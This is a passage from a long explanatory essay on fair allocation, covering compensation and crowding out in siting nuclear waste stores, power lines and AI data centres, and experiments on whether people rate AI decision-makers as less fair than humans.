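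Better information may not protect people either. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tested five models as buyers and sellers, varying which side was informed. Standard economic theory predicts that the informed side will do better, but with all five models it did worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sellers, for example, finished 0.41 behind their buyers on a standardised measure of gains when the seller knew more, and 0.36 ahead when the buyer knew more. The informed agents may have given away too much of what they knew. At least 97.5% of negotiations ended in a deal under every condition, so an agreement was no sign that the gains were evenly split.

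A useful disclosure would therefore have to describe results, because most people would learn little from being told they are using Haiku 4.5. If owners knew that this agent typically sells the same item for $2.68 less and pays $2.45 more when buying, they could decide whether the cheaper service was worth it. To produce such figures, the supplier would need to test its agents against one another, as Anthropic did.

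Disclosure informs people without giving them an alternative. Someone who learns that their agent is weak, can't afford a better one and needs the deal for food or rent is in the same position as Olsaretti's worker. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) considers how unequal access to agents, and differences in their quality and number, might concentrate power among people who already have resources. It also considers whether cheap, widely available agents could instead help ordinary customers by comparing prices, spotting deceptive ones and bargaining for them. Pattison and colleagues similarly hope that agents will give ordinary people the kind of help from lawyers and brokers that is now mostly limited to the wealthy. A weak agent might then leave a poor tenant better off than before but still worse off than her landlord, whose agent is stronger. Her consent would be easier to defend if she could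 turn down the landlord's terms and still have somewhere to live.

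## Paying communities to accept unwanted facilities

A city that has given its losing households a hearing and a sympathetic phone call could also offer them money. Governments have tried this most often with waste storage sites, prisons and power lines, which a whole country uses but few people want next door. Planners call choosing a location for such a facility "siting", and they call neighbours' resistance the NIMBY ("not in my backyard") problem.

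Siting a facility is a clearer test of payment than a housing list, because many people gain a little, a few bear most of the burden, and the total gain is often large enough to compensate them. Suppose a waste store is worth 10 francs to each of a million people and does 2,000 francs' worth of harm to each of 2,000 villagers. The country gains 10 million francs and the village loses 4 million. If taxpayers pay each villager 3,000 francs, or 6 million in total, each villager ends up 1,000 francs better off and everyone else is still 4 francs ahead.

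On this reasoning, some villagers who would have refused will now agree, and nobody who would have agreed without payment has a reason to refuse. Because the store does the same harm either way, if acceptance falls after an offer of money, people must be reacting to the offer itself or to something they infer from it.

### A village that would have said yes for nothing

In 1993, Switzerland had four communities left on its list of possible burial sites for low- and mid-level radioactive waste. One was Wolfenschiessen, a village in the canton of Nidwalden. The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee arranged a survey there and in several other places. *Fairness and competence in democratic decisions* (Oberholzer-Gee, Bohnet and Frey, 1997) reports that more than 500 people answered over 60 questions in home interviews that took about an hour.

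Interviewers asked people to imagine that Nagra, the cooperative Swiss electricity companies had set up to dispose of the waste, had proposed their community, that federal experts had examined the plan, and that parliament had decided to build there. They asked whether people would vote for the plan at a town meeting, then repeated the question, adding that parliament would pay every resident a yearly sum. Depending on the respondent, the sum was $2,175, $4,350 or $6,525.

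In one survey of 305 residents, 50.8% agreed to the store without payment and 24.6% agreed with payment. In another survey of 206 residents, agreement fell from 41.0% without payment to 27.4% with it. These figures come from the two economists' 1997 paper, which is summarised in *Crowding-out* (2013), a post on the blog Solving for Pattern.

People who said yes to a nuclear waste store generally considered it potentially dangerous and expected it to lower the value of their homes, as Marginal Revolution's *When are people OK with nuclear waste?* (2013) recounts. They said yes because the waste had to go somewhere and they thought they had obligations as citizens. In Wolfenschiessen, more than a third of residents called accepting the store a "national duty".

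Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that the money had weakened this sense of duty. Economists call this crowding out, meaning that people become less willing to do something out of duty or public spirit once they are offered payment for it. A villager who would have accepted the store for nothing, as a service to the country, is selling something once money is offered, and may think the price too low or the sale distasteful.

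### Other explanations for the fall

Some people who would have accepted $2,175 might have refused it in the hope of a better offer. To check, the interviewers offered more to everyone who had refused, up to $8,700 a year for those who had turned down the largest sum. Only one person changed their mind. The size of the first offer also made no difference to acceptance, which is hard to explain if people were weighing the money against the harm.

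The money might also have frightened residents, since a government that offers $6,525 a year to live near something may know that it is worse than it looks. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked people whether they saw a connection between the size of the payment and the level of risk, and only about 6% did. That is decent but not conclusive evidence against the explanation, because the question was about the size of the payment, and people might be alarmed by any offer at all.

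The order of the questions is a bigger weakness. Everyone was asked first about accepting the facility without payment and then with it, so no group heard only the paid version. A person who has just agreed without payment may take the second question as a sign that the interviewer doubted their motives. Someone who heard about the money from the start might not react that way.

### How an offer can lower support

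Simora, Frondel and Vance (2018), in *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines?*, write the argument as an equation adapted from Frey and Oberholzer-Gee. A resident chooses a level of support, s, to make this quantity as large as possible:

u(s) = p(s) × (b − e + r) + m(s, r) − c(s)

The chance that the facility goes ahead is p, which rises with support. If it goes ahead, the resident gets a benefit b, suffers a harm e and receives a payment r. The satisfaction of doing the right thing is m, which depends on both support and payment. The trouble of supporting the project is c.

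A larger payment can raise or lower a resident's support for a facility. The resident receives the payment only if the facility is built, and extra support makes that more likely, so a larger payment gives the resident more reason to support it. But the payment may also reduce the satisfaction the resident gets from supporting the project. Suppose a little more support raises the chance of building by one percentage point. Another 1,000 francs of payment then makes that support worth 10 francs more. If the same 1,000 francs takes away 15 francs' worth of satisfaction, the resident supports the project less than before.

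If payment doesn't affect the satisfaction people get from doing their duty, more money always increases support, as standard economics predicts. Simora and colleagues also allow for a threshold above which the sense of duty no longer matters and larger payments raise support again. The equation shows that an offer can reduce support even if people weigh costs and benefits, but it can't show how often this happens or where the threshold lies.

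The idea is older than the Swiss survey. Richard Titmuss argued in 1970 that paying for blood would make people less willing to donate it, but Frey and Jegen (2000) note in *Motivation Crowding Theory* that he had no serious evidence. Meanwhile, psychologists had begun to find in laboratory experiments that rewards could make people lose interest in tasks they had enjoyed. Frey and Jegen give two reasons. People who feel controlled by a reward stop seeing the action as their own choice, and people whose good motives go unrecognised stop acting on them. But a reward that people see as support can strengthen their motivation.

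Some psychologists dispute the laboratory evidence that payment undermines motivation. In the 1990s, Judy Cameron, David Pierce and Robert Eisenberger pooled the experiments and called the effect "largely a myth". Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan replied in 1999 with a larger analysis of 97 experimental effects, which found that money and other tangible rewards reliably undermined people's interest in interesting tasks. They said the sceptics had included boring tasks, which people had no wish to do anyway. Frey has a stake in this dispute because he helped run the Swiss survey. The experiments on interesting tasks are also only indirect evidence about siting, since people don't live near radioactive waste for enjoyment.

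The point about boring tasks suggests that an offer can crowd out a sense of duty only in people who have one. *Public Attitudes Toward Siting a High‐Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* reports a survey of 1,001 people in the state about a national store for highly radioactive waste at Yucca Mountain. Researchers offered some of them rebates of $1,000, $3,000 or $5,000 a year for 20 years. Opposition did not fall significantly, but support did not collapse as it had in Switzerland when payment was offered. People's willingness to accept the store depended on how serious they thought the risk was, especially to future generations, and perceived risk depended partly on their trust in the Department of Energy.

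### The German power line experiment

Simora and colleagues dealt with the problem of question order by assigning people at random to three groups. They asked 6,568 German household members to imagine a new overhead power line through their immediate neighbourhood and to vote on it in a referendum. Everyone first read that Germany needed more lines to move to renewable energy. One group received no offer. Another read that the community would get a yearly payment for each household, which it had to spend on nature and the landscape, as German law requires. The last group read that every household would get the money directly. The table gives the percentage who voted for the line.

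| Yearly payment per household | Paid to the community | Paid to the household |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| €100 | 64.7% | 62.0% |
| €250 | 64.6% | 61.4% |
| €500 | 67.7% | 64.4% |
| All three amounts together | 65.5% | 62.6% |

The payments to communities had no detectable effect. Payments to households lowered support by about four points overall. The falls for €100 and €250 were statistically significant, but the fall for €500 was not, which might be a sign of the threshold in the equation. The researchers offered no sum above €500, so they could not see whether support would have kept rising.

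Even the clearest effect was much smaller than the Swiss one, which was 26 points in one survey and nearly 14 in the other. It is also uncertain, because none of the payments had a statistically significant effect when the researchers left out city residents, who are unlikely to get an overhead line. Significance was lost partly because the sample shrank by more than a third, but the estimates also changed, and the effect of paying the household €500 became slightly positive. The safest conclusion from Germany is that payment did not help, and it is much less certain whether it did harm.

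Simora and colleagues had the 1,583 people who refused the line despite an offer of payment choose their reasons from a list. More than half did not want the landscape spoiled, and only 10% thought the payment too low. About 37% said the offer suggested the line would have negative consequences. That is much higher than the 6% in Switzerland, though the questions differed, and people may agree more readily with a reason they find on a list.

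The offer cannot have turned all of the 37% against the line. In the group offered money for their own household, about 37 in every 100 people voted no, so about 14 in every 100 both voted no and gave this reason. But only about four more in every 100 voted no than in the group without an offer, so most of those who read the money as a warning would probably have refused anyway. Reading the money as a warning could still explain the whole four-point fall in support, so the German results don't show whether people had lost a sense of duty or gained a fear.

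Other studies have found that payment can help. Simora and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which community payments slightly raised acceptance of power lines in most European Union countries, though not in Germany. *Nuclear waste in my backyard* (Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised choice experiment in which people supported nuclear power less when a waste store might be built nearby. The researchers inferred that some people wanted the benefits of nuclear power without its burdens, and found that economic incentives reduced the problem. Payment evidently doesn't always crowd out support, and the Swiss survey is an extreme result.

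### Rules for choosing the site

The interviewers in the Swiss survey also described seven ways of choosing a site, all restricted to technically suitable places. Respondents rated each from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 6 (completely acceptable). The table shows how many of 206 respondents outside Wolfenschiessen gave a rating of 4 or more.

| How to choose the site | Rated acceptable |
|---|---|
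| The government negotiates until a community agrees | 70.4% |
| Experts propose a site, and the community and canton can refuse (the rule at the time) | 57.8% |
| Foreign experts decide | 34.9% |
| The country votes in a referendum | 33.5% |
| A lottery gives each site an equal chance | 26.2% |
| The government promises generous payment to communities willing to take it | 20.4% |
| The community that would pay least to avoid the store gets it | 2.9% |

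Respondents disliked the offer of generous payment, even though they understood that a community could refuse it and ranked it second for the influence it gave local people. More than three times as many accepted negotiation, which also lets a community refuse and might well lead to a deal that includes money. The difference seems to be that a community helps set the terms in a negotiation but can only accept or refuse an offer of payment.

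Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues then estimated what made a rule acceptable. Each extra point for fairness, again on a scale from 1 to 6, typically raised the chance that someone would find a rule acceptable by 10 to 15 percentage points. Each extra point for safety raised it by 3 to 7 points. The time a rule took made no significant difference, and neither did the respondent's income, age or sex. People who thought negotiation gave residents more influence found it more acceptable, but people who thought the same of the existing rule found that rule slightly less acceptable.

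People who found the siting rule more acceptable were also more willing to host the store. Each extra point of acceptability went with an 8-percentage-point higher chance of agreeing, so a rating of 5 instead of 2 would go with an increase of about 24 points, nearly as large as the fall after the offer of money. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1996) reach a similar conclusion in *Fair siting procedures*. Willingness to accept a store depended largely on how people judged its risks and economic effects, but adding the siting rule to the model improved its predictions. They also found that the acceptable rules were essentially the fair ones.

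This is the best evidence from siting that a fair process can make people accept a burden. But the researchers didn't assign different rules to different communities. People who don't much mind the store may see whatever rule brings it as fairer, just as people in the Swedish experiments rated a process fairer when it gave them the decision they wanted. The 24 points therefore probably overestimate what a better rule would achieve.

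### Why people rejected the lottery

The Swiss respondents ranked a lottery fifth of seven for fairness, although economists have often recommended it as the fair way to share a burden because it ignores wealth, connections and personal dislikes. Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues cite an Austrian survey in which 62% called an equal-chances lottery unfair, even though they were told that the sites were about equal on everything respondents had said was important.

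One explanation is that people want decisions to be both fair and competent, and a lottery ensures only fairness. People accept lotteries when someone has already ruled out unreasonable results. An army that drafts by lot, for example, first excludes children and the elderly. In the seventeenth century, the University of Basel appointed only scholars it considered able to teach anything, then assigned them to subjects by lot, and the mathematician Jakob Bernoulli ended up teaching medicine. Prices can allocate goods competently but don't ensure fairness, so people accept them once they think everyone started from a fair position.

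For the flats, this suggests that people would reject a lottery among all 100 households but might accept one among those that the ranking can't separate, since the city would already have checked their need. Software could easily run either lottery. The theory doesn't cover whether such a lottery is morally right, and it doesn't quite fit its main example, because the Swiss lottery also included only technically suitable sites. Perhaps the respondents didn't trust the experts who had judged the sites suitable.

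### What voters did

In June 1994, the citizens of Wolfenschiessen voted to accept the nuclear waste store, and that November they approved the necessary zoning changes. By then, the developer had promised the community yearly payments, so voters accepted a package that included money a year after a survey in which offering money had halved support. The payments differed from those in the survey, since the community negotiated them and they didn't go to each resident, so the vote does not refute crowding out. But it shows that people who tell an interviewer they would refuse a paid offer may accept one.

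Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues regarded Wolfenschiessen as a rare success and credited Swiss democracy for it. In 1990, 53% of voters had rejected a proposal to abandon nuclear power, so opponents could not easily argue that the country should never have produced the waste. Local people, who had the most to lose, could also refuse the site, so their consent was good evidence that the plan was safe, and outsiders found it hard to object.

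But the canton of Nidwalden also had a veto, and its voters refused the project in 1995. They refused a revised plan in 2002, and the developer gave up on the site. Parliament then removed the cantons' veto, which Swiss researchers had praised, in a nuclear energy law that took effect in 2005. Under the new rules, voters can demand a national referendum on a site, but the people living around it can't stop it alone.

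In 2022, Nagra proposed storing Switzerland's radioactive waste at Nördlich Lägern, an area north of Zurich. It also commissioned a survey from gfs.bern, *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance*, published in 2024. About 71% of respondents agreed that the region should receive a reward as long as it was not excessive, while 53% thought property values would probably fall. The objection to an excessive reward is consistent with the idea that people accept payment as compensation but dislike it as a way to buy their consent. But Nagra has an interest in the result because it wants to build the repository, and the country has not voted on the site. The last time researchers found majority support in a Swiss survey, voters rejected the project.

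In Sweden, a community accepted a nuclear waste store while keeping its right to refuse. SKB, the company responsible for the country's nuclear waste, first looked for volunteers in the north. It left Storuman after voters there refused further investigation in 1995, and left Malå after voters did the same in 1997. It then turned to municipalities that already had nuclear facilities, and in 2009 it chose Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar, over a site in Oskarshamn. Östhammar's council approved the store in October 2020 by 38 votes to 7, and the government gave permission in January 2022.

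In 2009, before the site was chosen, the nuclear companies agreed with the two municipalities to support local development with up to 2 billion kronor. About three-quarters would go to the municipality that did not get the waste store, because the other was expected to gain jobs and investment. A municipality would therefore get less of this money if it took the waste, which makes it hard to call the payment a bribe.

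The agreement and the veto alone do not explain why Östhammar accepted the facility. The municipality had hosted a nuclear power plant since 1980, so its residents knew the industry and many depended on it. Storuman and Malå had the same right to refuse the same company, and both used it. A right to refuse makes acceptance better evidence of what residents want, although in Östhammar the council gave consent, not the residents in a referendum.

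### Data centres built for AI

Some of the newest siting disputes concern data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI companies need to train and run their models. The centres use a lot of electricity and often water, and neighbours complain of noise. Companies and local governments decide where to put them, so the disputes are evidence about payment and process when people choose the site, but not about how anyone would react if software chose it.

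In June 2026, the developer NorthPoint wrote to every household in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, offering each eligible household a $10,000 "grant" if NorthPoint got approval for the first of as many as 15 data centre buildings on 1,300 acres (TechSpot, *A developer offered every household in a Pennsylvania town $10,000*, 2026). About 4,500 households were eligible, so the grants would total $45 million. NorthPoint planned another $120 million over 15 years for the police department and other local purposes. The Sunday Dispatch's *Project Hazlenut developer anounces $165 million community benefits package proposal* (2026) described the whole as a community benefits package.

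The $10,000 grant was worth two months' income for the median household in Hazle, which earns about $60,000 a year. Brent Miles, NorthPoint's chief marketing officer, said he thought of it at a public hearing, to answer the question "What's in it for me?" Some residents were interested, but many called it a bribe. People who rejected it cited noise, falling property values and mistrust (Tyson, 2026, *Data center developer offers $10,000 checks to 4,500 households*).

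Nobody has published a count of how many households would take the money, so it is unclear whether the offer raised or lowered support in Hazle. Opposition came before the offer. The township had rejected the project on zoning grounds the previous November and had temporarily banned data centre construction, and NorthPoint had challenged the rejection in court. Many of the Swiss already accepted hosting as a duty when they were asked about payment, while people in Hazle got an offer from a company that was fighting their local government. If few people in Hazle had felt any duty to host Amazon-linked computers, the money had little sense of duty to crowd out, and Nevada is a better comparison than Wolfenschiessen.

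National opinion looks similar. Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll of 2,500 registered American voters. Pollsters asked what one-time cash payment they would accept to have a data centre near them. A majority chose the option that no amount would be enough. Among the rest, the median was about $10,000, but the average was $146,000 because some people entered $999,999, the highest figure the survey allowed.

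NorthPoint's $10,000 offer happens to match that median. But only a minority of people named a price, and half of those would want more, so the offer would satisfy roughly a quarter of voters at most.

The poll has the usual weakness of hypothetical questions, since it is easy to refuse a million dollars that nobody is offering. It also had no group that answered without any mention of payment, so it can't show that money lowers support. Heatmap links its findings to the 2026 midterm elections, in which Democrats did well after attacking data centres. On 21 October, President Trump had urged companies on social media to pay communities a "dividend". The election is weak evidence about payment because his appeal came less than two weeks before the vote, few people had received such a payment, and people vote on many other things.

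### Refusing the money and objecting to the deal

Residents of Hazle who turned down the grant had different objections. Many thought $10,000 was far less than the likely fall in the value of their homes. A larger payment or a guarantee of house values could meet that objection. People worried about noise and water might want a quieter building with a different cooling system, and might refuse any sum until they got one. Those who dislike AI in general may want no building at all.

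Other residents objected to how NorthPoint had made the offer. Ed Parks, who lives next to the site, accused the company of trying to "drive a wedge" between people directly affected and people living a couple of miles away. The flat payment explains his objection. If a home beside the site loses $30,000 in value and one three miles away loses nothing, a $10,000 grant leaves the first household $20,000 worse off and the second $10,000 better off. If most households are distant, a majority can favour the project, but that would not amount to consent from the household next door. Payments that rose with the harm would be less equal but probably fairer.

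Calling a payment a bribe is also a complaint about process. Compensation pays for harm, whoever agreed to it, while a bribe buys a decision. NorthPoint made its grant depend on approval and announced it after the township had refused, with the case still in court. That timing makes even a generous payment look like an attempt to get around the refusal. The same sum might have looked different if the company had negotiated it with the township before asking for permission, or if some of it had gone to residents whatever the township decided, as the Swedish companies arranged for the losing municipality.

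Secrecy makes this worse. Some residents suspected that local officials and NorthPoint were hiding important details. In August 2026, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, banned nondisclosure agreements between local governments and data centre developers. An official who has signed one may know how much water or power a project will need but be unable to tell the people living beside it. Without that information, residents can't judge whether $10,000 is a good price, and their agreement is poor consent. They may also reason, as about 37% of the German refusers did, that anyone offering money has something to hide.

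Developers often try to win support for a project with community benefits agreements, contracts that promise a town money, jobs or services. In the Swiss ratings, negotiation did far better than an offer of generous payment, which suggests that how the parties reach an agreement matters at least as much as the sum in it. A package that a developer announces by letter is closer to the payment offer than to negotiation.

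Better bargaining would not win over everyone in Hazle. Someone who thinks the buildings will ruin the place where they live can find the talks open, the terms fair and the money generous, and still vote no. In Heatmap's poll, more than half of voters said that no payment would change their answer. A developer who treats all opposition as anger about process will keep improving its offer to people who have already rejected the project for other reasons.

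## Whether people judge AI deciders differently from human ones

To test whether people judge AI deciders differently, a housing office could draw up one list for its flats, then tell half of the losing households that an official had ranked them and the other half that AI had. Any difference in their reactions would come from the label, since nothing else about their cases had changed. Researchers in Germany ran almost this experiment with course topics instead of homes.

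### One algorithm, two descriptions

Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, studied 39 courses at the Catholic University of Eichstätt-Ingolstadt in which students had to divide up topics for presentations and projects. Students entered their preferences in an online tool. In 20 courses, the lecturer announced that an AI would assign the topics and that the lecturer would have no say. In the other 19, lecturers said they would assign the topics themselves, then paused for two or three minutes to make this believable. The same matching algorithm assigned the topics in every course.

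In about half the courses of each kind, the lecturer also told students that the process was fair. Afterwards, 329 students answered a questionnaire on scales from 1 to 5.

| Average rating | AI, described as fair | Lecturer, described as fair | AI, nothing said | Lecturer, nothing said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall fairness | 3.78 | 3.79 | 3.66 | 3.77 |
| Trust | 3.98 | 4.02 | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| Satisfaction | 3.59 | 3.40 | 3.50 | 3.56 |
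| Outrage | 2.10 | 2.01 | 2.13 | 1.77 |

The researchers had expected students to prefer the lecturer, but the fairness ratings barely differed. An ordinary significance test cannot tell whether a label makes no difference or the study was too small to detect one, so they used Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data if the label matters divided by their probability if it doesn't. For overall fairness it was 0.19, so the data were about five times more probable if the label made no difference. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should now give the label about a 16% chance of mattering. The Bayes factor for the assurance of fairness was also 0.19.

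Students who thought their own topic was favourable rated everything better. The Bayes factor for the link between favourability and overall fairness was at least 10^42.

Odds of five to one are only moderate evidence, and the odds for trust and outrage were slightly lower, at about four to one. Those two measures also show the largest gaps between lecturer and AI in the table, in the courses where nobody had called the process fair. The Bayes factors for whether the assurance changed the effect of the label were 0.49 for trust and 0.41 for outrage, which Esch and colleagues count as inconclusive. A larger study might find that people trust an AI a little less than a lecturer when nobody has called the process fair.

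The strong result, about favourability, has a different weakness. The researchers asked students how favourable their allocation had been instead of controlling who got a good topic. This question was in the same questionnaire as the others, so a student in a good mood might have marked everything high.

The study also provides little evidence about voice, because every student entered preferences and so had the same say. Hearing a lecturer call the process fair didn't give anyone more. No AI took part either, so the students were reacting only to the mention of it. Esch and colleagues conclude that universities could use AI for tasks like this without fearing a bad reaction. That seems reasonable for course topics, where students who lose out have to give a talk on something they find less interesting.

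### A judge who always rules against John

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) had 1,710 Americans read about John Smith, who loses his legal case in every version of the story. Some read that he failed to get a refund for a $2,500 camera, some that a court refused him bail on a drug charge, and some that he received the longest possible sentence for manslaughter.

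The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm made the decision, and described both as highly competent. They also varied whether John had a hearing. In the algorithm's hearing, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions. Finally, they varied whether the decision was interpretable. An interpretable decision followed a flowchart that showed John how much each factor had counted and what would have changed the result. This is closer to showing how the decision was reached than to giving reasons for it, because nobody justified the flowchart to him.

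The researchers then repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story. The table gives the change in how fair people thought the procedure was, in points on a seven-point scale.

| | Three stories | Bail only |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| Hearing instead of none | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| Interpretable decision instead of an opaque one | +0.305 | +0.295 |

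In the bail experiment, a hearing and an interpretable decision together raised fairness ratings by 0.582 points, almost exactly as much as using an algorithm had lowered them. People therefore rated an algorithm that offered both about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting".

But the two features also helped human judges, and the researchers detected no difference in how much. People still rated a human judge who held a hearing and made an interpretable decision as fairer than an algorithm that did the same. So the features make up for an algorithm's disadvantage only if the human alternative is worse than it could be, which is quite often true. A housing office with two officials can't give 100 households a proper hearing, but software perhaps could, and residents might think it just as fair as the officials. An office that already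 hears everyone would probably seem less fair if it switched to software.

Participants judged how John had been treated but had lost nothing themselves. Those who read about a hearing also had to take the researchers' word that the algorithm could understand him. The experiments ran in September 2020 and March 2021, when few people had talked to a machine that could answer sensibly.

### Beliefs about accuracy

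Chen and colleagues also examined why people preferred the human judge. Participants estimated how often the decider got cases right and rated how thoroughly it had considered the facts, how well it understood John, and whether John would feel he had been able to make his case. The researchers estimated that beliefs about accuracy explained 29.3% of the gap in the bail experiment, beliefs about thoroughness 27.3%, understanding 12.0% and voice only 2.0%.

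If that is right, the gap should shrink as people see algorithms make accurate decisions. But the estimates rest on the strong assumption that nothing else made people both doubt the algorithm's accuracy and think it unfair, which the researchers say they can't check. Although they adjusted for trust in legal authorities, a general dislike of computers would also lead people to make both judgments.

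A study of government decisions points the other way. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, had 1,598 Americans read about three uses of prediction: sending police to areas at risk of violent crime, admitting pupils according to their chance of graduating, and placing refugees where they were likely to find work. Each participant read about one way of dividing the work between humans and software, applied to all three uses, and none learned what had been decided about anyone.

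| Who decides | Fairness, 1 to 7 | Accuracy, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| A human, who always checks the case and also sees the software's assessment | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| A human without software | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| A human who usually follows the software | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| Software alone, with no power to override it | 4.64 | 4.83 |

People rated the combination of software and close human involvement as the fairest, partly because they expected it to be the most accurate. They rated software alone as less fair than a human alone, even though they thought the two were about equally accurate. When Hermstrüwer and Langenbach accounted for beliefs about accuracy, this difference in fairness ratings hardly changed.

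The two studies have different implications for a city. If people distrust software because they think it makes mistakes, the city can publish its error rates and wait for trust to grow. If they object to a decision that no human can override, lower error rates won't help, and the city would need to leave an official in charge. Neither study settles which explanation is right. Participants in Chen and colleagues' experiments judged a court, where people may expect more from a human than they would in an office that places refugees. The two teams also asked about accuracy differently, one as a percentage of correct decisions and the other on a seven-point scale.

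The differences between the four arrangements were also small, and all four scored above the middle of the scale. People saw no difference in fairness between a human deciding alone and a human who usually followed the software. This fits the loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, in which having an employee check doubtful cases did not improve perceived procedural fairness. Having an official sign off on most of the list without reading it seems to do little to make the process look fairer.

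### Passing or failing

Participants in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study judged only the procedure, while those in Wang, Harper and Zhu's *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) also received a result of their own. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. The site awards some workers a "Masters" qualification, which gives them access to better-paid tasks. The researchers told 579 workers that an experimental algorithm would examine their record and decide whether they qualified, then passed or failed them at random. They revealed only at the end that the result meant nothing.

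Workers also saw how often the algorithm made mistakes about different groups. In one version, its error rates were nearly the same for every group, at about 6.4%. In the other, they were 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women, and 0.7% for white workers and 6.4% for Asian workers.

Failing lowered workers' ratings of the algorithm's fairness by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, and unequal error rates lowered them by 0.40. Workers who expected to fail also rated the algorithm lower when they did. Four features of how the organisation built and used the algorithm, including how much information it published and whether staff reviewed each decision, together explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings.

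This doesn't prove that people care more about themselves than about discrimination. The researchers chose how large to make the difference in error rates and presented it in a table of percentages. A larger difference or a more vivid description might have lowered ratings by more than failing did. Still, the result suggests that asking users can be a misleading way to measure fairness. If the city surveyed its 40 new tenants, their answers could look reassuring even if the software had treated the south badly.

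Unequal error rates lowered the algorithm's ratings more when additional information about it was published or when people learned that an outside company had built it. Publishing more information had no clear effect on ratings on average, but it seems to have made people less forgiving of unequal error rates.

### A good result that people still called illegitimate

Bystanders react differently to discrimination. Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, ran nine surveys of between 384 and 538 people, each of whom read 20 to 30 short descriptions of a company's algorithmic decision. The decisions concerned online adverts, music playlists, removed videos, hiring and insurance claims. For each one, people used a slider, scored from −100 to 100, to show how far they agreed that "This decision is legitimate". They decided for themselves what "legitimate" meant.

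When the descriptions gave only the decision and its result, people rated good results 33 on average and bad ones −4. When people also read that the decision rested partly on race, the average for good results fell to −34, about 30 points below the average for bad results with no mention of race.

Wang and colleagues found the opposite priority, probably because the two studies were designed differently. Their workers were judging an algorithm that had just passed or failed them, whereas Martin and Waldman's respondents were judging what had happened to strangers. Unequal error rates can also look accidental, while using race to choose whom to hire looks deliberate. So residents who read about the flats in a newspaper may be quicker than the winning households to object to a list that disadvantages the south.

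The surveys also compared safeguards, and only a right of appeal clearly helped. Bad results scored 18 on average when people read about an appeal, compared with −4 in the survey that mentioned no safeguard. Good results still scored 36, so the appeal closed about half of the gap between good and bad results. Part of that improvement may reflect differences between the surveys. In the one survey that covered results and all the safeguards, an appeal scored only about 8 points higher than a notice that a computer had made the decision, and an impact assessment scored lower than the notice. The use of race was again hard to offset, since decisions that used it scored well below zero even with an appeal.

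### When transparency helps

Two more experiments tested whether people care less about what a system gives them when they know how it works. In *AI Resource Allocation* (2025), Esch, Werner and colleagues told 929 German adults that an AI was dividing work tasks, working-time arrangements, garden plots and kindergarten places among them and 40 other people. Participants stated their preferences and were assigned their preferred option in two of the four cases, chosen at random. They knew that they were testing a system and would not really receive anything.

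Some participants learned nothing about how the AI decided, some read a short summary of the factors it considered, and some got a technical account with a diagram of a neural network and a table of the other people's preferences. The researchers expected the short summary to work best, but the evidence was strongly against any overall effect of the explanations on fairness, trust, acceptance or willingness to use the system. Getting the preferred option improved all of these. It also raised ratings of how fair the procedure was, although the procedure was the same for winners and losers.

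The researchers in the 2025 study assigned the good results at random, so a student's good mood can't explain why people who received what they wanted thought more highly of the process. This supports the weakest part of the study on course topics. However, the 2025 study compared AI deciders only with one another, so it doesn't show whether people forgive a human's bad decision more readily than an AI's.

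In *Factors Influencing Perceived Legitimacy of Social Scoring Systems*, Loefflad, Chen and Grossklags (2023) found that transparency mattered when people played for money. Their 148 participants, mostly students in Munich, played repeated rounds of a trust game in groups of four. In each round, one player could send up to 10 tokens to another, who received double the amount and decided how much to return. If the first player sent all 10, the second had 30, including their own 10, and fairness required returning 15 so that both had the same.

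In two versions of the game, a scoring system graded each player from A to E and lowered the grade when they returned too little. Other players could look up the grade before deciding whether to trust someone, so a low one could cost money. In the transparent version, players knew the score behind their grade, how each round had changed it, and the cutoffs between grades. In the other version, they saw only the grade. A third group had no grades and got only reminders to be fair.

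In the opaque version, players who had liked their experience were much more likely to think the system's procedures were just. The estimated strength of this link was 0.77, and 0.83 among players who got only reminders. In the transparent version it was 0.26, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Average ratings were also higher with transparency, both for how just the procedures were (4.14 against 3.77 on a five-point scale) and for legitimacy (3.78 against 3.50).

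These results are encouraging for anyone who hopes that process can win over people who do badly, but they are fragile. Each version had only about 50 players, and the true link in the transparent version could be as high as 0.61. The researchers warn that their method can't establish causes. Their measures also overlap, because a question about being treated with dignity counted towards both how much players liked their experience and how just they thought the procedures were. Players who felt controlled by the system were less willing to comply, but only when they could see how it worked.

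The difference between the two studies may come from what people could do with the information. The players in Munich could use it to protect their standing in the next round, while the German adults could not use a diagram of a neural network to get a kindergarten place. Similarly, in Lee and colleagues' study of divided snacks, ratings rose after people could change the division, and an explanation alone seemed to do little.

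### Why the experiments disagree

The table shows how much fairer people rated the human decider than the machine, as a share of the full rating scale. It includes the experiment by Newman and colleagues on promotions and layoffs.

| Decision | Who it affected | Human lead |
|---|---|---|
| Promotions and layoffs (Newman and colleagues) | Workers in a story | 12% |
| Bail (Chen and colleagues, larger experiment) | A defendant in a story | 10% |
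| Policing, schools and refugees (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach) | Nobody in particular | 4% |
| Course topics (Esch and colleagues) | The students themselves | 2%, with evidence favouring no difference |

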